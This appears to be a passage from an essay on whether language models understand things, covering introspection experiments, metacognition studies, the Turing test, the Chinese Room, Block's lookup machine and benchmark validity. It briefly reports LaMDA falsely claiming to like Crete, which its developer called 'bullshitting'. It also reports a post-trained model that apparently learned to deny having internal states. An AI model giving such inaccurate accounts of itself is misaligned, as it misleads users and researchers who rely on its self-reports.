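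Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, asked which stage of training produces the ability to detect planted thoughts. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted. After post-training, it had no false alarms but detected few planted concepts. The team suspected that the model had learned to deny having thoughts while learning to refuse harmful requests. When they removed the pattern of activity linked to refusal, detection rose about sixfold, but the model also gave some false alarms.

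| Study and model | Detected a concept | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues: Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

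The wording of the question can matter as much as the training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in a model during an earlier part of a conversation and stopped planting it before they asked about it, so the model could detect it only through stored activations. When the prompt contained only the question, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% if a concept had been planted and 0.2% if not. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised these figures to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document cut a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

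These results make a model's denials hard to interpret. The Qwen model's middle layers carried a clear signal of the planted concept even when its most likely answer was "no". A researcher who asked only the bare question would have concluded that the model couldn't detect anything.

### What the models detect

In Lindsey's experiment, the only unusual trials were those in which the model's activations had been altered, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought on these trials as well. They still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was added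 as a possible answer.

Singh and colleagues argue that a simple mechanism could explain such results. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would detect injections reliably, but it wouldn't represent its own states as states. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they accept that a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from, so failing to tell an injection from a suggestive prompt doesn't rule introspection out.

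Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested a model on a related task. They gave it nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question. Chance is 11.1%. Early in pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could learn to report it without any wider access to its own workings.

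A disturbance can also affect a model without showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes planting a "pain state" that changed a model's behaviour. The model could be trained to name the state without error, but without that training, asking about it produced barely more reports than in matched controls, with a maximum difference of 2.2 percentage points.

All of these experiments test whether a model can report a concept planted in its processing. A report of understanding would have to be about something much less conspicuous, such as whether the model has represented how the steps of a proof depend on one another. Success with planted concepts makes it only slightly more plausible that such a report could be accurate.

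### Predicting one's own errors

A model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong has something closer to a sense of its own understanding. Simpler tests of self-knowledge have given conflicting results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model could after training on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, models' judgements about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage in that kind of test to similarity, since a model can predict similar models fairly well and is most similar to itself.

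Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics not used in training. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from asking the models in words and the second from a trained probe on their activations.

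The models' confidence tracked accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions. On less familiar topics it tracked consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one answer over the rest. Consistency is 1 − H/log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is about 0.88 either way.

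Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge because the model gets it from its own state. They compare accuracy on familiar topics to third-person knowledge because an observer could also get it by watching how the model does on similar questions. If they are right, it is the first-person knowledge that carries over to new subjects, but it can't distinguish a firm error from firm knowledge. Similarly, a psychic who thinks he made someone trip can't tell from his own conviction whether he did.

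Ordinary conversation also biases models' confidence in answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when they gave it than when the user did. In one cluster of wrong answers, their confidence was close to 0% for the user's answers and up to 60% for their own.

### Three philosophical objections

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject: Introspection in Large Language Models*, argues that no experiment of this kind could establish introspection. She criticises a functional account developed by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, among others, which says that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. The account doesn't require consciousness.

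Zakharova first objects that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, she points out that different computers may process successive steps of a conversation, with only the written record linking them. A model's reports about its thoughts would then be like a fictional character's diary, which can be detailed although the character doesn't exist. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, however, the written record wasn't the only link, because the model drew on stored activations that the record didn't contain. That is still a far weaker link than the lasting memories, beliefs and desires that connect the stages of a person's life. But Zakharova allows that some might attribute introspection to a subject that exists only for a moment, and such a subject could still give accurate information about a momentary state.

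Zakharova's second objection is that models judge themselves from public text, so they can be wrong about whose state they are reporting. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. Her example is an experiment in which a model estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, from what it had just written. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model, given the same text, does this just as well.

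The objection applies to the temperature experiment but not directly to concept injection, where the text is the same with and without the planted concept. But Lederman and Mahowald's control question raises the problem there in another form. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so it's unclear whether it recognized what it detected as its own.

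Zakharova objects that the functional account makes introspection too common. A smart heating system monitors its own thermostats, adjusts them and sends updates to the owner's phone, and nobody thinks that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that a thermostat's states aren't mental. She replies that the same mechanism could operate on mental and non-mental states, so the account doesn't identify anything distinctive about introspection as a process. That may be true, but we can name a process for what it is applied to, as we do with portrait and landscape photography, which can use the same camera.

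We can look for evidence of comprehension without settling much of this dispute. A model's report of its own understanding would be useful if it varied with that understanding, whether or not there is a subject behind it. Drivers rely on a fuel gauge, which doesn't introspect, because its reading varies with the fuel. But they trust it because someone has compared it with the tank, and a model's reports would likewise need to be checked against separate evidence of its understanding.

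### Reports and outside checks

This suggests an argument that first-person evidence already depends on proxies:

1. A report of understanding is evidence only if it is more likely when understanding is present than when it is absent.
2. We can find out whether this is so only by comparing reports with other signs of understanding.
3. Those other signs are proxies, such as explanations, predictions and test scores.

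The first premise is just a definition of evidence. The second is too strong for a person judging her own case. Nobody tests their memory before relying on it, and nobody could without remembering the results. Perhaps she may also trust her sense that a step in a proof follows, unless she has a reason not to. The illusion of explanatory depth is a reason to doubt her sense that she understands how a zipper works, but not a reason to doubt every simple inference. When we judge other people, we can also assume that they are built roughly as we are. A model shares neither our bodies nor our upbringing, and it learned to talk about itself by imitating us, so the second premise holds for models.

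Whether the third premise holds depends on what understanding is. If it is an ability, tests measure it fairly directly. If it includes an experience, measures of it depend partly on first-person reports. Zakharova cites the view that every other measure of consciousness derives from introspection, directly or indirectly. For example, scientists accept a pattern of brain activity as a sign of conscious experience because it occurs when people report having one. On that view, a proxy for the experience of seeing why something is so would first have to match the reports of people who had that experience.

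A more general counter-argument is that if first-person understanding is untrustworthy, so are the tests that people build with it. People rely on their own understanding to write a test and decide which answers are right. Rozenblit and Keil, for example, needed expert explanations. Lindsey used a language model as his grader, but people still had to decide what the grader should count as a success.

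Understanding something is different from feeling that one understands it. A physics teacher's answer key is good if its answers match how objects fall, however she felt when she wrote it. People can also make their judgements easier for others to check. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists preregister their studies by writing down their predictions and methods before they see the data. A failed prediction then exposes a gap that a satisfying explanation might have hidden. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a formal proof. These checks reduce how much depends on any one person's insight, but someone still has to judge whether the prediction follows from the theory, or whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about.

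Reports of understanding and the checks on them depend on each other, but both can still be useful. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They then used thermometers to show that people misjudge lukewarm water after holding a hand in icy water. Teachers and researchers have checked human reports of understanding in a similar way many times, so we know roughly where those reports fail.

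Researchers have run very few tests of models' reports. The experiments so far have checked them against planted concepts, the models' own behaviour and answers to multiple-choice questions. A more direct test would ask a model to rate its grasp of many proofs and check whether the ratings predict how well it can adapt each proof when a premise changes. The ratings would have to predict this better than those of an outside model that had read the same proofs, because otherwise the model's report would add nothing to what an observer could tell.

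## Whether behaviour alone can show understanding

If researchers have to check a model's reports of understanding against its abilities, perhaps they could ignore the reports and look only at its behaviour. Alan Turing proposed something close to this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the interrogator tries to tell them apart. Turing asked how often the interrogator would be wrong if a machine took the man's place. In what is now called the Turing test, the machine tries to pass for a human being. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five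 minutes of questioning.

One of the objections Turing considered was the "argument from consciousness". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing replied that on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this solipsism by adopting what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

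Jefferson could ask for evidence beyond behaviour, such as how the machine came to write the sonnet, without asking to be the machine. But Turing expected him to accept an oral examination like those used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In Turing's example, a machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

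Whether a system's behaviour appears to show understanding depends largely on how hard the examiner tests it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a program of about two hundred lines that did well in friendly conversation but badly when probed. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed that your father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, but it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its limits. It is therefore better to ask, as Rapaport suggests, whether a language model consistently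 passes many Turing tests with many judges than whether it has passed "the" Turing test.

Turing's behavioural test is usually described as a practical shortcut, but Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that adopting it was also a decision about what counts as evidence. If only behaviour counts, two systems with the same outputs must get the same verdict, even if one reasons and the other looks up its answers. He compares this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to discuss inner processes until the late 1950s. To show what psychologists gained by abandoning it, he cites a 1971 experiment in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Response times rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as if people were turning the object in their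 minds. This pattern would not have appeared in a record of right and wrong answers.

That is a good argument against judging only by whether answers are correct. But response times are behaviour too, so the experiment supports richer behavioural tests at least as much as it supports examining internal workings. Turing also seems to have claimed less than Konigsberg suggests. The computer scientist Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) quotes a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether machines can pass the test is not the same as asking whether they think, but is near enough for his purposes.

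### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that behaviour alone is not nearly enough to show understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program can answer no, although the story never says so.

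Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives others, and they identify the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he does understand. His argument runs as follows:

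1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The third premise is a first-person one. People outside the room see equally good answers in both languages, but the man can tell that the English stories mean something to him and that the Chinese ones are "meaningless squiggles". Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. One of the most influential arguments against relying on outside tests therefore starts from someone's own sense that he doesn't understand.

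That sense is fairly trustworthy here. People overestimate how well they understand zippers, but hardly anyone who can read a language believes that he can't. Someone outside the room could also check by asking the man in English whether the Chinese story mentioned a hamburger, and he wouldn't know. The first premise is more doubtful, because it assumes that if running the program produces understanding, the understanding must belong to the man.

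### Whether the man speaks for the room

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it would then be just a part of him.

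Even if Searle memorises the rules and still doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nothing in him understands it. In general, a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a man's heart weighs 300 grams. Searle could say that understanding is different because he would know if it were going on in his head, but that assumes his introspection reaches everything there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment showed that a system's report can miss information the system holds, though that doesn't mean that the memorised rules understand anything.

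If someone passes a note into the Chinese room that asks in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?", the answer will be yes, because the room's answers match a native speaker's. Asked the same question in English, the man inside says no. Searle would dismiss the Chinese answer as symbols that mean nothing to the man. A defender of the systems reply would say that the two answers come from different subjects. Neither side can use the answers to settle the matter without first assuming who is reporting. The man's "no" is good evidence about his own understanding but weak evidence about the whole system's. It is weaker still if running a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions.

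Searle's argument is stronger when he asks why anyone should believe that a second subject exists. The only reason he can find is that the system passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough is the point in dispute. He adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, the stomach might understand things too. But in the systems reply, the reason for thinking the room understands is that it can hold a conversation, which a stomach can't do.

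The robot reply says that the room lacks contact with the things its symbols are about, and proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Many people also worry that chatbots lack this contact. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that we assume a person who remarks "It's raining" has felt rain on her skin, and that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Searle's first response to the robot reply is that he could sit inside the robot in place of the computer, receiving some symbols from the camera and sending out others that move the arms, without knowing it. Again, his ignorance shows only that he lacks contact with the world, while the robot as a whole has it. His better response is that anyone who says a program needs a camera and limbs before it can understand has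 accepted that the program isn't enough by itself.

Searle accepts that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind "as long as we knew nothing more about it". He would drop that belief if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. He also thinks that machines can understand, since brains are machines, but only if they have causal powers equal to the brain's. He considers it an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could have those powers.

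### Learning systems and the rulebook

Language models don't follow rules that a person wrote in advance. Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese Room is persuasive because of how people picture the program, and that this picture no longer fits. The picture assumes, first, that a designer fixes the rules and that the symbols have no relations beyond those the rules state, so that "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to anything else. It also assumes that the system has no access to what it is processing. The first assumption fails because training gives a network internal patterns in which related things lie close together. Kim cites Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts as evidence that the second is partly false. Kim says none of this proves that the models understand, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

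These changes don't affect the numbered argument much. The man could in principle do a trained model's arithmetic by hand. With a hundred billion weights and one multiplication per second, he would need over 3,000 years for each token, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle meant his argument to cover any program. He considered one that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which the man would run by opening and closing valves on water pipes.

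Learning makes the systems reply sound more plausible. Searle says that the Chinese part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, but this poorly describes a network that has learned how the things in a story are related. It may also poorly describe his own rules. To answer any question about any story as well as a native speaker, the rules would have to capture how hamburgers, anger and paying the bill are related, or else list an astronomical number of answers.

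Kim suggests dividing understanding into three dimensions: structural (how well a system's internal states reflect relations in the world), self-modelling (its access to those states) and phenomenal (its conscious experience). In this scheme, the Chinese Room has plenty of experience, because the man is conscious, but almost no structure or self-modelling. Kim concludes that experience alone isn't enough for understanding. But the man has the experience and the rulebook lacks the structure, so the scheme isn't describing a single subject here. It is more useful for sorting evidence. An examination like Turing's bears mainly on the structural dimension and, like a test score, provides little evidence about the phenomenal one.

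### A machine that stores every conversation

Block addressed the possibility of an astronomically long list in 1981. He first improved the behavioural definition of intelligence so that it no longer depended on how gullible the judges are. Under the improved definition, intelligence (by which he meant having thought or reason) is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, has no intelligence.

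People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines that a huge team has recorded every one in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the people who made the recordings.

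He compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. Once we learn this, we stop thinking he is a genius, and we haven't changed what we mean by "genius".

If Block is right about his machine, behaviour doesn't constitute understanding. Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's two conditions, the machine would count as understanding everyday conversation, since it scores well and never gives a ridiculous answer. They could accept that result, but most people would see it as a reason to doubt their definition.

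McDermott thinks people reach Block's verdict because they look at the simple search routine and ignore the table. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert it into a table of everything it would say, without anyone acting out the conversations. If we credited the original program with mental states, McDermott argues, we should credit this optimised version with them too. This answers Block's claim that the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the replies, since nobody wrote them, but it is a less convincing reason to say that the table understands. The procedure used the connection between umbrellas and rain when it built the table, but the table doesn't use that connection when it supplies a remark about umbrellas.

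A different reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of how it produces that behaviour. If the behaviour can't be separated from how it is produced, Block's example doesn't show that inner processes matter. One difference in behaviour is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its makers finished recording. Block answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the latest news either. But a castaway could think about the news once someone told him.

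### What no machine could store

Nobody could build Block's machine. A conversation of only 100 words, with 1,000 possible words at each step, has 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, possible strings. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom stored one string, the machine would need the atoms of 10²²⁰ universes.

Most of those strings are nonsense, so suppose only ten words make sense at each step. That still leaves 10¹⁰⁰ strings. The machine could save space by storing just one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator contributes half the words, this reduces the number to 10⁵⁰, about the number of atoms in the Earth. A conversation of this length takes less than a minute to read aloud. Block gives a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour-long test of 100 sentences.

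This doesn't trouble Block, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Such a claim has to hold in every possible case, so a merely possible machine can refute it. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing didn't define thinking and needed to claim only that any machine that does well at his game in the actual world thinks. McDermott doesn't see what difference this makes. It matters a great deal for evidence, though perhaps little for a definition, because a good conversation is stronger evidence of understanding when a machine would be less likely to produce it without understanding, and machines that can't exist in the actual world don't raise that likelihood.

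The arithmetic rules out only pure storage. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. The hybrid wouldn't have to be perfect, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. We can conclude that a machine that copes with long, unpredictable questioning must use a method far more compact than a list, and so exploit regularities. These might be regularities in the subject matter or only in how people talk about it, and we may not be able to tell which from a conversation.

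Even this conclusion holds only if the interrogator can ask anything. A machine can pass a test of 100 known questions by storing 100 answers, as LOOK-UP does with its table of falls. Turing's interrogator makes this hard by choosing each question based on the last answer.

### Other minds

We judge people from the outside too, which seems to support giving machines the same treatment:

1. We credit other people with understanding because of their behaviour alone.
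2. A machine could behave in the same way.
3. The same evidence deserves the same verdict.
4. So we should credit such a machine with understanding.

According to what Searle calls the other minds reply, we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answers that the question is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. That answer works against someone who thinks understanding consists in behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who agrees with Searle about what understanding is and wants to know how to recognise it.

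A more direct answer is that the first premise is false. Konigsberg argues that when a woman says she is in pain, you rely on more than her words. You also know that she has a nervous system that processes injury, that she learned what pain is by feeling it as a child, and that she shares your evolutionary history. With a machine, behaviour is the only evidence. Searle similarly argues that we believe dogs and apes have minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us.

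Block rejects behaviourism, but he gives an example that limits this answer. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We write for their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists on both sides discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. Understanding therefore can't require a shared constitution, although a shared constitution can still be evidence of it. The Martians' behaviour is also better evidence than a language model's, since they presumably developed their science and films without copying ours, while the model was trained to imitate human writing.

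Because other people have the same basic makeup as we do, we have good reason to think that they can feel pain and that they can understand things at all. But a teacher can't use this to work out which of her pupils understand fractions, because they all have the same kind of brain. She has to ask them questions. Even with people, most of the evidence about whether someone understands a particular subject comes from behaviour.

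The teacher should still use what she knows about her pupils to interpret their answers. She knows roughly how much a child can memorise, so if a pupil solves ten problems she has just made up, she can be fairly sure he didn't remember the solutions. A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar problems, so the same ten answers are weaker evidence that it understands fractions. It may also make mistakes that no child with the same score would make.

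So the third premise is true, but identical behaviour isn't always equally strong evidence of understanding. A fair standard would judge both people and machines by how likely the behaviour is if the understanding is absent. Teachers can judge this for children from long experience. For a machine, researchers need harder tests, or knowledge of its training and internal workings.

### Real and fake understanding

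In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) describes his conversations with LaMDA, a language model developed by Google, where he worked. He argues that it is unclear how anyone would distinguish real understanding from fake, and that until we can, "we should probably just retire the idea of 'fake understanding.'" A philosopher might object that LaMDA only manipulates symbols and has no sense of what it means for something to break, but Agüera y Arcas answers that this claim is hard to dispute only because no evidence could prove it false.

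Agüera y Arcas is right that a difference no evidence could reveal isn't worth much argument. But people often call understanding fake for reasons that others can check, as when a student has memorised the answers or a chess player copies a grandmaster's moves. Agüera y Arcas himself says that LaMDA was "bullshitting" when it told him it liked the island of Crete, since it had never been to an island.

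One of his examples shows how to check. He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke, and LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball and it broke, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin. A program that always chose the last object mentioned would have got the second sentence wrong, and one that always chose the first would have got the first sentence wrong. A program that had learned only that "bottle" and "violin" often appear near "broke" would have got both right. He could have tested for this by asking about a bowling ball made of thin glass and a bottle made of solid steel.

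## What a benchmark score is evidence of

Someone who talks to a system can follow a good answer with a harder question, such as one about a bowling ball made of glass. A benchmark's author has to choose every question in advance, so she needs a reason to expect high scores to come from understanding and not from something else. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. Their tests need what Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called construct validity in 1955. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the property, or construct, it is meant to measure.

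As Branford and Kraft note in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Cronbach and Meehl applied construct validity to any quality that is not "operationally defined", that is, not defined by the procedure used to measure it. If "legal understanding" meant passing the bar exam, nobody could sensibly ask whether the exam measures it. Most people mean more than that, so they need to show why the score is evidence of understanding.

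### A bar exam for a graduate and a model

Most US states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they practise. A typical exam has multiple-choice questions, essays and short practical tasks, such as writing a memo from a file of documents. Suppose a graduate and a language model get the same score on the same exam. Four kinds of validity affect whether that score is evidence of legal understanding.

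Content validity requires the questions to cover every important part of the subject. An exam that covers only contracts and crime is poor evidence that someone understands property law. Even careful authors can fail to match their questions to the subject. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions to match US school-science standards, and kept only those that three other models accepted as accurate and on target. A former science teacher then reviewed the questions and found that some didn't match the standards. Although the title refers to understanding, Schroeder and colleagues present their scores as a measure of performance, not of underlying competence.

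Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other measures of the same property, and discriminant validity requires that they don't mainly track a different one, such as reading speed. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, in this case as a lawyer. Each kind of validity rests on different assumptions for the two candidates:

| Validity | Assumption about the graduate | Assumption about the model |
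|---|---|---|
| Content | She studied the untested topics in the same way as the tested ones | Its skill on the tested topics extends to the others |
| Convergent | Her score fits her grades and her supervised work with clients | Its score fits its results on legal tests with other authors and formats |
| Discriminant | She couldn't have memorised enough past questions to pass without knowing the law | It didn't see the questions, or close variants, in training |
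| Predictive | Graduates with higher scores become better lawyers | Models with higher scores do better legal work once a firm adds its own database and reviewers |

Law schools and employers have known many graduates, so they have some grounds for what they assume about a graduate from her score. Similar knowledge of people makes it possible to write a keystone set, a few questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept being tested. These grounds don't carry over to a model just because it gets the same score as a person.

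The bar exam's predictive validity is easier to measure for models than for law graduates. Graduates who fail can't practise, so nobody finds out how good they would have been as lawyers. But researchers can give the same legal files to models with high and low scores and see whether the scores predict the quality of the work.

### How benchmark authors justify their scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often papers that present language-model benchmarks include an argument that the tests are valid. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out those that didn't present a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. For each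 benchmark, an expert filled in a fixed questionnaire about the property it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

To check the questionnaire, a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers. Agreement between the two reviewers averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level of agreement, the questionnaire's percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of the property being measured. Bean and colleagues judged only about half of these definitions, covering roughly 41% of all the benchmarks, to be widely accepted. Evidence of construct validity came with 53.4% of the benchmarks, though the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete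 real-world tasks.

About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on old AIME problems wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

They make eight recommendations to authors of benchmarks:

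- define the property, and state what the definition leaves out;
- measure only that property, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format;
- choose questions that represent the whole range of the task;
- disclose any reuse of older datasets, with their weaknesses;
- check for contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, and hold some questions back;
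- report uncertainty when comparing models;
- study the errors, to see whether they come from a lack of the property or from something else;
- argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid.

Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. Its creators also presented it as a probe of reasoning. The case for that wider claim is much less clear, because solving a word problem also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. The same scores can therefore be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without naming the claim.

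### Looking for the ability behind the scores

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks that researchers who want to measure reasoning should begin with a theory of how it relates to other properties, rather than by writing reasoning questions, as most do. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network. It predicts how a property relates to other properties and to the tests that measure them, and on their account the property's name gets its meaning from these relations.

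Freiesleben builds his example on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organise human cognitive abilities. It puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. A researcher would then proceed as follows:

1. She writes down the network. Reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing sequences and evaluating syllogisms. It should go with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
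2. She builds a benchmark for each task, with items such as "1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?", and checks that it agrees with other people's benchmarks for the same task.
3. She combines the task scores into a weighted reasoning score and computes how it correlates with the other scores across many models.
4. If the correlations don't match the network, she revises either the benchmarks or the network.

The fourth step is the hardest. Freiesleben cites studies in which language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. The reasoning benchmark might be bad, or reasoning might relate differently to memory in a machine. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, but admits there is no simple rule for deciding. Researchers who can always adjust the theory to fit the scores can keep almost any benchmark, so the method's strictness depends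 on how willing they are to reject one.

Freiesleben prefers networks to two rival accounts of validity. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. This is close to what a model-based account of understanding requires. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding, since the behaviours that researchers have traced to mechanisms inside language models are mostly narrow ones, such as addition. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben objects that this does little to help researchers say what they are trying to measure.

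Borsboom replies to defenders of networks that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben accepts that correlations don't prove a cause. But if a real ability produces the scores, it should also produce the predicted correlations, so their absence would be evidence against such an ability.

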